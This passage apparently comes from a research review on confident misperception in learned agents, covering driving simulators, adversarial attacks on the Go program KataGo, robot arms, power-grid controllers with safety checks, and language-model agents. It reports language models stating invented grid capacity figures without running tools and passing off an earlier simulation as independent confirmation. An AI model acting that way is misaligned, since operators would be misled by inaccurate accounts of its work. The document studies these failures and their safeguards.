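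An agent may fail a task like this because it misperceived its situation, because it perceived the situation correctly but chose a bad action, or because it lacked the skill to do what the situation required. A robot that drops a cup because its grip slips, for example, has not misperceived anything. The claim at issue concerns only confident misperception, and average scores in the lava test cannot show whether that occurred. However, Rainbow estimates the range of returns each action might bring, so researchers could in principle check whether it predicted success just before it stepped into the lava.

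### Driving on unfamiliar roads

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, came closer to separating these causes. Using the driving simulator CARLA, they trained agents to imitate recordings of its autopilot in one town. Two leading methods had achieved almost 100% success when other researchers moved them from that town to a second one. Filos and colleagues chose harder changes, including turns at unusual angles, hills, roundabouts and busy streets. A trial counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

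Their own agent used an ensemble of models, each of which scored a possible path by how likely an expert would be to drive it. A rule then combined the scores. As an invented example, suppose three models give a path straight across a roundabout's central island scores of 9, 1 and 2, and give the path around it 6, 5 and 6. An optimistic rule, which uses each path's highest score, selects the path across the island. A pessimistic rule, which uses the lowest score, selects the path around it, as does averaging the scores.

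The table gives the percentage of successful trials. The last two rows show a camera-based agent and the agent that taught it, which received the true state of the simulated world directly from the software.

| Agent | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Ensemble, optimistic rule | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| Ensemble, average | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
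| Ensemble, pessimistic rule | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |
| Camera-based agent | 0.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Its teacher, given the true state | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 65.5 |

The two rules for the ensemble differ only in how they use the models' scores. On roundabouts, switching from the optimistic to the pessimistic rule raised success from 6% to 42%. The ensemble could therefore find a safe path in many trials where the optimistic rule chose a bad one, so lack of skill does not explain those failures. In those trials, at least one model probably gave a dangerous path a high score and the optimistic rule followed it. The gain on unusual turns was smaller and is uncertain, with standard errors of 9 and 14 percentage points.

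The last two rows help show which failures came from perception. In busy streets, the camera-based agent succeeded in 20% of trials and its teacher in 65%, which suggests that many of the agent's failures there happened because it failed to see something. But the teacher failed in every roundabout trial despite having accurate information about the road, so better sensors would not have helped it. It either chose badly or had never learned the manoeuvre. On hills, the camera-based agent did much better than its teacher, so the difference between their success rates does not measure perception alone.

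Filos and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds earlier. The spread of the ensemble's scores for its chosen path was a useful warning sign, but the single model's likelihood for its own path did not predict the crashes. The two measures were not tested on the same set of scenes, because each method had its own crashes. Still, the single model's result is consistent with an agent acting on a wrong judgement with no sign of doubt.

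A warning did not always prevent failure. The pessimistic rule still failed in 58% of roundabout trials, and Filos and colleagues give examples in which the models disagreed strongly but the car could not recover. When no candidate path is good, choosing the least bad one is not enough, and the car has to stop or hand control to a person.

### Predicting the movements of other road users

Simulated roads can differ from real ones in ways that affect the results. Filos and colleagues also tested their ensemble on recordings of traffic in Boston and Singapore, where it predicted a driver's path better than a single model did. However, they could not control whether the test scenes differed from the training scenes.

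Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, addressed this by dividing existing recordings in a new way. They took about 45,000 scenes that Waymo, a self-driving car company, had recorded on public roads. Instead of choosing test scenes at random, they held out scenes that were unusual in one specific respect. They did this in three ways:

- *BackgroundAgents* holds out the 15% of scenes with the most road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour, and removes those road users from the test.
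- *EgoSafeShift* holds out the 15% with the highest scores for safety relevance, such as scenes in which several vehicles cross the car's intended path.
- *Environments* holds out roads with a distinct layout, mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings.

Navarro and colleagues trained four established models and a simple baseline that used only the car's own past movement, without the map or other road users. Each model predicts six possible paths for a road user. The error is the distance between the user's true final position and the closest of the six. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path passes within 0.25 metres of another road user's true path. The table shows how each measure changed from familiar to held-out scenes.

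| Held-out scenes | Error, mean of all five models | Error, baseline alone | Collision rate, mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +0.6% | +1.2% | −0.2% |
| *BackgroundAgents* | +21.1% | +12.3% | −21.9% |
| *EgoSafeShift* | +10.9% | +3.0% | +25.6% |
| *Environments* | +13.0% | −4.6% | −5.4% |

The baseline helps to separate unfamiliar scenes from hard ones. It never receives other road users as input, so removing them cannot affect it, yet its error rose by 12% in *BackgroundAgents*. The crowded scenes were therefore harder to predict for other reasons, and the missing road users cannot account for the full 21%. *Environments* gives better evidence of a shift. Its straight roads were easier for the baseline, but the error of all four established models rose by between 8% and 37%.

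Larger errors did not always bring more predicted collisions. Of the three shifts, only *EgoSafeShift* clearly raised the predicted collision rate, yet it had the smallest average increase in distance error, so a developer who looked only at distances would have rated it the mildest. In *BackgroundAgents*, removing road users may itself have lowered the collision rate, since it left fewer to hit.

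The published figures also give some information about confidence. One measure adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ to the distance error, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the closest path, so subtracting the distance error leaves the average penalty. For Wayformer, the model with the smallest distance errors, the penalty rose from 0.475 on familiar scenes to 0.542 in *BackgroundAgents*, so the model gave less probability to the path that turned out best. The average does not show whether the model spread its probability more evenly, which would be a useful sign of doubt, or shifted it to a wrong path, which would be the start of a confident error.

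Another model, AutoBot, had a penalty of about 0.694 in every condition. A model that always gives its six paths equal probability would get this penalty, $(1 - 1/6)^2$. If AutoBot does this, its probabilities are useless as a warning.

None of these models drove a car. They received recorded positions instead of camera images, so the results cover errors in predicting what road users will do next, not in detecting them.

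### A Go program that lost while predicting victory

The most direct measurements of an acting agent's confidence before it fails come from the board game Go. Two players place stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning. It searches through possible continuations and applies the same network to the positions it finds.

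Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training took. Their program lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. Human amateurs can beat this program, but it won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 evaluations per move, enough to play at a superhuman level.

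For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The opponent's estimates of the same games were less extreme and changed more slowly. In some games, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth before it settled on defeat. KataGo therefore made the moves that led to its loss while estimating that it had nearly won, which matches the pattern in the power-grid scenario.

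KataGo received the exact position of every stone, played under the rules it had trained on, and had ample general skill, but it misjudged a particular kind of position. Wang and colleagues traced part of this error by comparing the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity differed clearly in a few channels of one layer, and training the network on ring-shaped groups changed the same channels. This supports the view that the network misjudged the group itself, rather than judging it correctly and then choosing a poor move.

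More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million evaluations per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer. Search checks the network's first evaluation, but it uses the same network to evaluate later positions. It therefore has the weakness that Amodei and colleagues described for safety checks that depend on the system they are meant to check.

### Attempts to repair the Go program

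In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 evaluations per move. It still captured ring-shaped groups, in a slightly different way. The repair made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness, since the opponent still won 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000 evaluations per move.

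*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested networks with more than twice as much of this training. A new opponent won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, with KataGo at 512 evaluations per move. It repeatedly led KataGo to give away two stones. These positions did not involve rings, the kind of unfamiliar position the developers had trained the network on. This attack weakened more at high levels of search than the ring attack did.

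These win rates are weak evidence about natural shifts, such as a storm or a new road layout, because the opponents searched for the positions that KataGo judged worst, while natural conditions are not chosen to defeat a particular model. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the weakness, which suggests that it rarely decided ordinary games. But the weakness covered more than one sequence of moves. A Go expert among the researchers learned the ring attack from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked online version of KataGo. An agent can evidently be highly skilled on ordinary positions and still make a broad class of confident errors.

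### Robot arms in rearranged scenes

Robots are increasingly controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard tests use the same tasks as the training data and move the objects only slightly. A model that has memorised its movements can therefore score above 90%.

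*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks one at a time and tested ten models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four models completed.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
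| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Layout of objects | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

Across all ten models, a new camera viewpoint lowered the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points, a new starting pose by 60, and a new background by 23. A high score on the standard test did not predict which model would perform best under these changes. π0 outscored π0-fast on the unchanged tasks, but from a new viewpoint it completed only 16% of them, while π0-fast completed 66%.

 

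Newer models do better on some of these changes. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to the scene the robot observes instead of to fixed coordinates. It completed 66.0% of tasks after a change in starting pose, compared with 50.3% for the best of the ten earlier models. The gain was small with a new camera viewpoint, from 66.4% to 69.7%. The model still failed about a third of tasks under each change. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each model with its own performance on undisturbed tasks in the same test software, so that differences between laboratories' set-ups are not mistaken for differences in robustness.

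### Why the robots failed

Zhou and colleagues examined how the arms failed. In one task, the arm was told to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. These failures are harmless in a simulator, but a kitchen robot that grasps whatever stands in the usual place could pick up bleach instead of dressing and pour it on a salad.

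When the researchers moved an object instead of removing it, the arm reached for where the object had been. OpenVLA and π0 completed no tasks once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units. A stronger model, π0.5, still completed some tasks at distances up to about 0.4 units. In one group of position changes, it completed 38% of tasks, while the other two completed none.

Fei and colleagues ran further tests to find out which inputs the models used. With all cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero, so the models did depend on images. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, so it had not needed the instruction there. When the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to keep handling the original object. The new instruction had little influence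 on the arm's movements, even though the model had a clear view of the scene and the skill to complete the old task.

Another test by Zhou and colleagues points to bad choices as a separate cause of failure. A model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both in sequence. It could evidently recognise the objects well enough to do each task alone. Perception may still have played some part, since the stove may have looked unfamiliar with a bowl on it when the model had to turn it on.

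Misperception is hard to isolate in these models because they have no separate stage that outputs an object's position. An arm that reaches for an object's old position behaves as if it had misjudged where the object is, but the model may never have computed a position. Researchers could test this by giving the model the exact coordinates of each object. If the arm then succeeded, perception was the main fault, but not if it still reached for the old position. The comparison between the camera-based driving agent and its teacher is a similar test.

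The success rates in both robot benchmarks also don't measure confidence. A model that has learned only from completed tasks may have no alternative movement to make, however uncertain it is, so a robot grasping at empty air can look certain when it isn't. If a model generates movements as a series of discrete symbols, researchers could record the probability of each symbol. For other models, they could generate several movements from the same image and measure how much the movements differ. Without such measurements, these experiments establish that robots act on wrong inputs or ignore inputs, but not that the robots were confident.

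### From simulated failures to failures in use

Simulation is well suited to questions of cause and effect because researchers can repeat a trial with one detail changed, which investigators of a real accident can rarely do. When Fei and colleagues move only the camera and success falls, the camera's position caused the fall. Filos and colleagues change only the rule that combines an ensemble's scores, so the rule accounts for the difference in success, apart from chance.

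Like the tests with corrupted photographs, these tests cannot measure how often such changes occur in use. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of tasks with the usual camera viewpoint and 59.7% with a changed one. If the viewpoint changes in 1% of a robot's tasks, its overall success rate is 96.7%, and the problem would be easy to miss. If it changes in half of them, the rate is 78.4%. Only records from robots in use can show which figure is closer.

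## Evidence from power grids

Power grid control rooms already have ways to catch incorrect estimates of demand, so an agent could cause the overload in the 2016 scenario only if those checks failed or if it acted without them.

### How a control room knows the state of its grid

Meters at substations report voltages, power flows and the positions of switches every few seconds. Some readings are late, missing or wrong. A program called a state estimator therefore looks for the state of the whole grid that best fits all the readings, given the physics of electricity. In the usual method, it chooses the state $x$ that minimises

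$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $z_i$ is the reading of meter $i$, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter should read if the grid is in state $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's typical error.

In an invented example, one line brings power into a substation and two carry it out. The meters read 100 megawatts in, and 60 and 55 out. The flows have to balance, so at least one reading is wrong, but there is no way to tell which from these three alone. If a second meter on the incoming line reads 114, the reading of 100 is inconsistent with the others and the program can discard it. This works only when wrong readings conflict with right ones. If every meter reads 10% low because of the same scaling error, the flows still balance and the program doesn't detect the error.

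Operators then use the estimate to simulate the loss of each important line or generator in turn. If any single loss would overload the remaining equipment, they change the flows in advance. If the estimate is wrong, these simulations can be wrong too.

Both the alarms and the state estimator failed before the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated it, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working that afternoon without the operators noticing. Lines sagged into trees and disconnected, but no alarms appeared. The regional coordinator's state estimator treated an out-of-service line as in service, so it could not produce a usable result. Staff corrected the fault but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. The operators therefore did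 not understand how weak the grid had become, and did not disconnect customers in time to stop the failure from spreading.

The case involved no learned system, and the harm came from inaction rather than a confident wrong action. It shows only that a false picture of a grid's state can lead to very large harm.

### Learned controllers in a simulated grid

Researchers study learned grid controllers mainly in Grid2Op, a simulator developed by the French grid operator RTE. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio et al., 2025) describes how it works. The controller acts once every five simulated minutes, often by changing which lines, generators and customers are connected to each other inside a substation. If a line carries too much current, the simulator disconnects it and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. The usual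 score is the number of steps before a blackout.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested whether a fixed check makes learned controllers safer. Malik trained the controllers on a grid with 14 substations, where they could either disconnect one line or do nothing. The check simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the check blocks the action and the controller does nothing instead.

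Some controllers also had a two-level design, in which a learned upper level proposes a broad change and a lower level carries it out. Malik tested the controllers on the training grid, on the same grid with a forced line outage, and on a larger grid not used in training. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours. The table shows averages, with peak loading as a percentage of a line's limit.

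| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training grid | Learned, no check | 164.3 | 92% | – |
| | Learned, with check | 187.6 | 89% | Not reported |
| | Random actions, with check | 102.1 | 96% | Not reported |
| Training grid, forced outage | Learned, no check | 50.4 | 121% | – |
| | Learned, with check | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two-level, with check | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |
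| Larger unseen grid | Learned, no check | 200.0 | 88% | – |
| | Check without two-level design | 200.0 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two-level, no check | 200.0 | 98% | – |
| | Two-level, with check | 200.0 | 87% | 12.4 |

The forced outage gives the clearest evidence for the check, which tripled the survival of the ordinary learned controller. Malik concludes that learned controllers are brittle under stress and need both the check and the two-level design. The figures support the need for both less well. After an outage, the two-level controller survived every run, and the check blocked only one action in every four runs. That success may have come mostly from the controller itself, but Malik reports no outage test of it without the check.

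The check can also block an action without making the grid safe. Peak loading still averaged 114% in the outage test, because the outage itself can overload a line and the fallback is to do nothing, even when relieving the overload requires action.

On the larger grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, including the one with neither the check nor the two-level design. This result doesn't support the claim that unchecked controllers fail on unfamiliar grids. Malik also reports that a controller moved to another unseen grid survived 190.2 steps on average with almost no blocked actions, but gives no comparison with a controller that lacked the check.

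A run of 200 steps may be too short to reveal much. On the same 14-substation grid, Fabrizio and colleagues found that a controller that never acted survived for an average of 647 steps across ten test scenarios. Malik's unchecked controller averaged only 164 of 200 steps on that grid, even without forced outages, so it may have caused some of the blackouts by disconnecting lines unnecessarily. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different scenarios.

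Malik's paper has other weaknesses. It describes the larger grid as having 59 lines and 118 buses, or connection points, although connecting 118 points takes at least 117 lines. It still contains a drafting note about replacing the figures. Its results are best treated as preliminary.

More fundamentally, the controllers and the check both received the exact state of the simulated grid. In the 2016 scenario, the agent gets that state wrong. Suppose a line can carry up to 100 megawatts and is carrying 90, but the agent estimates 60. The agent proposes sending 30 more. The check runs a simulation from that estimate, predicts a load of 90, and approves the action, and the real line then carries 120. The check can stop an action that would be harmful if the estimate were right, but it can't correct the estimate.

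### Training on one grid and operating another

Operators often change their grids, for example by taking a line out for maintenance. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) studied how learned controllers respond to such changes. The researchers trained neural networks to copy a program that simulates many switching actions and picks the best. The training data covered a 14-substation grid with all lines working and with each of six lines out of service in turn. They then tested the networks with one of two other lines out.

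Neural networks that represented the grid as a graph, with its connections built into the calculation, performed better under the new outages than those that received the readings as one long list. De Jong and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how controllers of this type handle unfamiliar grid configurations.

Larger changes cause more trouble. In *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to save money by charging and discharging batteries while keeping voltages within limits. They used two local networks, with 34 and 69 connection points. They scored each controller by its savings, as a percentage of what an optimiser saved when it knew future prices and demand.

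| Network | Graph-based controllers trained on it | Controllers trained on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| 34 points | 70–75% | about 50% |
| 69 points | 53–59% | about 30% |

One controller design made electricity more expensive than it was without battery control when it was moved from the larger network to the smaller one. Moving controllers between the networks in either direction also caused more voltage violations than keeping them on a rewired version of their own network. Rewiring usually reduced savings only modestly, but one design's savings fell from 73% to about 55% when two connections in the same branch changed.

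These controllers had accurate readings of demand on the new network, but they had learned how batteries affected voltages elsewhere, and that relation no longer held. This resembles a semantic shift, in which the same action has different effects. The result is evidence that transferred controllers can act badly, but not that these controllers misjudged the current state of the network. Gao and colleagues did not measure the controllers' confidence.

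Controllers can fail even on the grid they were trained on. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a separate controller for each of three grids and tested it on that grid in five unseen week-long scenarios. Their controller kept the smallest grid running for the full week. On the largest, where an opponent could disconnect up to three lines at a time, it lasted about 36 hours on average, compared with nine for an ordinary learned controller and 60 for a specialised program built for that grid. The failures there may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as any shift.

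Their method replaces most simulation with a neural network that predicts the overload each action would cause. On the middle grid, it earned 95% of the reward that exhaustive simulation did, in about one two-hundredth of the time. But because the network's predictions are learned, both the network and the controller it guides could be wrong on an unfamiliar grid, whereas a simulation applies the same physics everywhere.

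### Language models that invent grid figures

Language-model agents for power systems mostly carry out engineering studies. Grid-Mind (Shamseldein, 2026) assesses whether a new power plant or large customer can connect to a grid. A language model reads the request, chooses among eleven software tools and explains the results. One tool finds the most power a connection point can accept by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the possible range and discarding half.

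During development, someone asked the agent for the maximum load at one point on a standard 118-point test grid. The language model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 megawatts without using the tool. The verified limit was 3.9 megawatts. The grid was only a test model, but on a real grid, an operator who relied on such an answer could approve a load far beyond what the grid could supply.

The reply contained no sign that the model had guessed. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models write correct and incorrect figures in the same format and with the same apparent confidence, so an operator can't tell them apart without running the calculation. But Shamseldein did not record the model's output probabilities, which might have shown that it was uncertain.

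Shamseldein added three safeguards:

- The instructions forbid the model from stating specific electrical values unless they came from a simulation in the same conversation or from a published standard.
- A fixed program recognises questions about capacity and sends them straight to the capacity tool, or asks for missing details, so the language model cannot answer from memory.
- Another program scans each reply for figures such as "X MW". If the agent used no relevant tool, it adds a warning that the figure needs a simulation.

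The routing program is the strongest of these because it does not depend on the model following instructions, but it covers only the questions it recognises. The scanner does not trace individual figures to their source, so an invented figure could pass without a warning if the agent ran any analysis tool during the same reply.

Shamseldein tested two language models with the routing program and the scanner turned off, then on. Each model called the right tool for all eight capacity questions in both conditions, and the scanner's rules detected no invented figures. The test therefore could not show whether these safeguards reduce the number of invented figures. Even a model that failed on 31% of such questions would get through eight without a failure about one time in twenty.

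When asked follow-up questions, the agent also invented details of limit violations instead of looking up the stored results. At other times, it described a simulation from earlier in the same conversation as a "historical study", which made one result sound like independent confirmation even when the number was correct.

### Tests of language models on grid problems

Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) wrote 200 questions about power systems for *PS-HalluBench* and put them to ten language models without tools. On average, the models answered 39% correctly. They did worst at identifying which voltage, line or generator limits a grid would exceed, with 22% correct. These averages include several small models, so they understate what the strongest ones can do. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 62.5% of the questions about limits correctly and 73.5% overall.

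Some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. One gave the voltage levels at both ends of a line and asked which way active power was flowing, but the direction also depends on the timing of the voltage waves at each end. The models responded correctly to 41% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 78% of the answerable ones in the same group.

Another question resembles the 2016 scenario. One line in a ten-point network is out of service, and an unreliable report suggests that point 7 has lost its connection to the main grid. The model must work out how much temporary generation point 7 needs. A model that accepts the report without checking the remaining connections may supply power where it isn't needed. Across all the questions with a false premise, the models reached the correct conclusion 55% of the time.

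GPT-5.4 answered 87.5% of questions correctly in each of these two groups, which also included questions with valid premises or enough information. Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure confidence or compare familiar grids with unfamiliar ones. Their study therefore documents errors that models make about grids, but does not show that distributional shift caused those errors.

GPT-5.4 answered 39 of 40 questions about network layout correctly when given a verified list of connections, up from 28. When asked to choose the best locations for small generators, it succeeded in 20% of cases alone and in 70% when it could test its proposals with a power-flow program over five rounds. A simple rule combined with the same program succeeded in 55%.

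An agent with access to tools can still miss the main dangers. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the 20 worst of 1,035 possible double line outages on a test grid. Each agent could check up to 80 cases by exact calculation, and an outage counted only if the agent had both checked and reported it. The table gives averages over eight versions of the grid, each with different demand and generation.

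| Method | Outages checked | Share of the 20 worst found and reported |
|---|---|---|
| Check the most heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% |
| Command-R | 19 | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% |

Mistral-Nemo stopped after using about a third of its checks. Mylonas and colleagues did not ask the agents how confident they were, so stopping early is not clear evidence of misplaced certainty. Command-R found 13% of the worst outages but usually failed to submit a report. None of the language models used the available tool for reducing the overloads, so the results concern missed dangers rather than harmful actions. The test used a simplified calculation that ignores voltage.

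Rojas and colleagues propose that an agent should report a number only if it comes from a trusted program and passes a separate check against physical and operating limits. In one of their trials, an agent built on this rule repaired 17 of 39 simulated failures and reduced limit violations by 52%. The rule prevents the language model from inventing results, but the agent may still fail to solve the problem, and the program may still start from incorrect data.

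### The authority of learned systems over real grids

None of these experiments gave a learned controller authority over a real grid. Fabrizio and colleagues describe control centres in which human dispatchers watch the network around the clock and send commands to remote equipment. In April 2026, Malik wrote that safety requirements and poor performance on unfamiliar grids still limited the use of learned controllers on real power systems.

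De Jong and colleagues, two of whom work at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, describe GridOptions, a tool that advises TenneT's operators on how to reconnect equipment to relieve crowded lines. It covers eight substations and is too slow for anything but planning a day ahead. Its suggestions come from conventional power-flow calculations, not a learned model, although its developers propose using machine learning to speed it up. One operator's tool doesn't establish what others do, but it illustrates how much software in use can differ from simulated controllers that act every five minutes.

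Learned or statistical forecasts already influence decisions on real grids, but in the PJM and French cases described earlier, people decided how to act on them. Writing about controllers, de Jong and colleagues say that reliable operation requires models that can cope with unexpected changes to the network.

### How close the 2016 scenario is to anything observed

The steps of the scenario have appeared separately, in different systems.

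| Step in the scenario | Closest observation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A learned system misjudges the grid | Grid-Mind's figure of 127 megawatts; false premises accepted in *PS-HalluBench* | A real grid |
| It does so with high confidence | Grid-Mind's definite answer | A measurement of confidence |
| It acts without an adequate check | Unchecked controllers in Grid2Op | A false reading of the grid's state |
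| The action overloads the grid | Overloads and blackouts in Grid2Op | Damage outside a simulator |
| A false picture of a real grid leads to large harm | The 2003 blackout | A learned system |

Each step can occur, so the scenario is plausible, but the grid evidence does not show that the first three steps lead to the fourth. The language models that invented facts about grids did not control the grids, and the simulated controllers that caused blackouts received accurate readings. Nobody measured confidence in either case.

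Researchers could test whether confident misperception leads to harm in Grid2Op, a power grid simulator. They could train a controller on accurate readings, then make the meters in one region read low and record the probability the controller assigns to each action. If it assigned a high probability to sending power to that region and overloaded a line by doing so, but did not with correct readings, the experiment would reproduce the full sequence of misperception, confident action and harm. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with a safety check that uses the false readings, and again with one that uses independent meters, to measure how much protection each provides.

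## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can ask an agent built on a language model how confident it is, which they could not do with the robot arms or most of the grid controllers. They can also read some of the reasoning it writes before it acts.

### What such an agent perceives

The language model in an agent receives one long text containing the task, the agent's earlier actions and whatever its tools have returned, such as a web page, a search result or the output of a program. Some models also receive screenshots. The model writes the next action, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The same network reads the text and chooses the action, with no separate output for what it perceives, so researchers have to infer a misperception from the action, the written reasoning or the network's internal activity.

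Several kinds of shift can affect a language-model agent. A website redesign is close to covariate shift, because the agent's inputs change but the "Buy" button still does the same thing. Outdated knowledge involves concept shift, because the right answer to the same question, such as "Who is the chancellor of Germany?", can change after an election. A session may also run longer than any in training, and its text may be full of the agent's own earlier mistakes. Finally, a tool that normally works may start to return wrong values. Training may not have covered this, and tests of tool use have mostly ignored it, according to Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*.

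### Predictions of success before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent built on the same model, which could read files but not run code, estimated the probability of success. It did so before the attempt, at three points during it, and after it, when it could see the finished change. In another version of the final review, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimates.

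| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After it, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The estimates were too high on average, and they barely separated successes from failures. Guessing would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 50% of the time, and estimates made after the attempt did so 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Estimates made before the attempt did slightly better for all three models, though with 100 tasks this may be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer less critical. In one task, the reviewer first gave an estimate of 45% because the agent would need the exact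 name of a browser setting. The reviewer raised it to 82% after seeing the agent's tidy code, but the code failed.

Claude's doubts during an attempt were no more useful. A quarter of the way through, it put its chance of success at 58% on average. By three-quarters, that estimate had fallen to 17%, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed.

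Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. The ordinary reviewer gave 72% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, compared with 45% for the reviewer told to look for bugs. In one case, the bug-seeking reviewer noticed that a change requested a new piece of data but that other code would still leave it out of the reply. It estimated a 25% chance of success, while the ordinary reviewer estimated 85%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about as much for successes (11 percentage points) as for failures (12), so it didn't help to tell them apart. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for failures than for successes, but those differences were not statistically significant.

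Comparing the predictions of different models didn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The tasks were hard, which makes high estimates look worse than they would on easier work. All three models now have successors, and no action depended on the estimates. The experiment didn't compare familiar and unfamiliar software, so it is evidence of overconfidence but doesn't show that distributional shift caused it.

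### Confidence at each step

An agent that is to stop before doing harm needs a useful confidence figure at every step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for the probability of eventual success at each step of text-based games and simulated shopping. Before training, its answers were close to useless. Hathidara then trained it with a reward that includes the term

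$$1 - (c - Y)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 90% earns an average of 0.43 and stating 30% earns 0.79, so honest figures pay best.

On recorded attempts, training raised the chance that a step from a successful attempt had higher confidence than one from a failed attempt, from 52% to 68% in the household game ALFWorld and from 46% to 85% in the shop. But a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output reached 79% and 80%, so some of the agent's apparent foresight came from its position in the attempt. In live tests, the trained agent could often recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an agent needs to do if it has just misread something.

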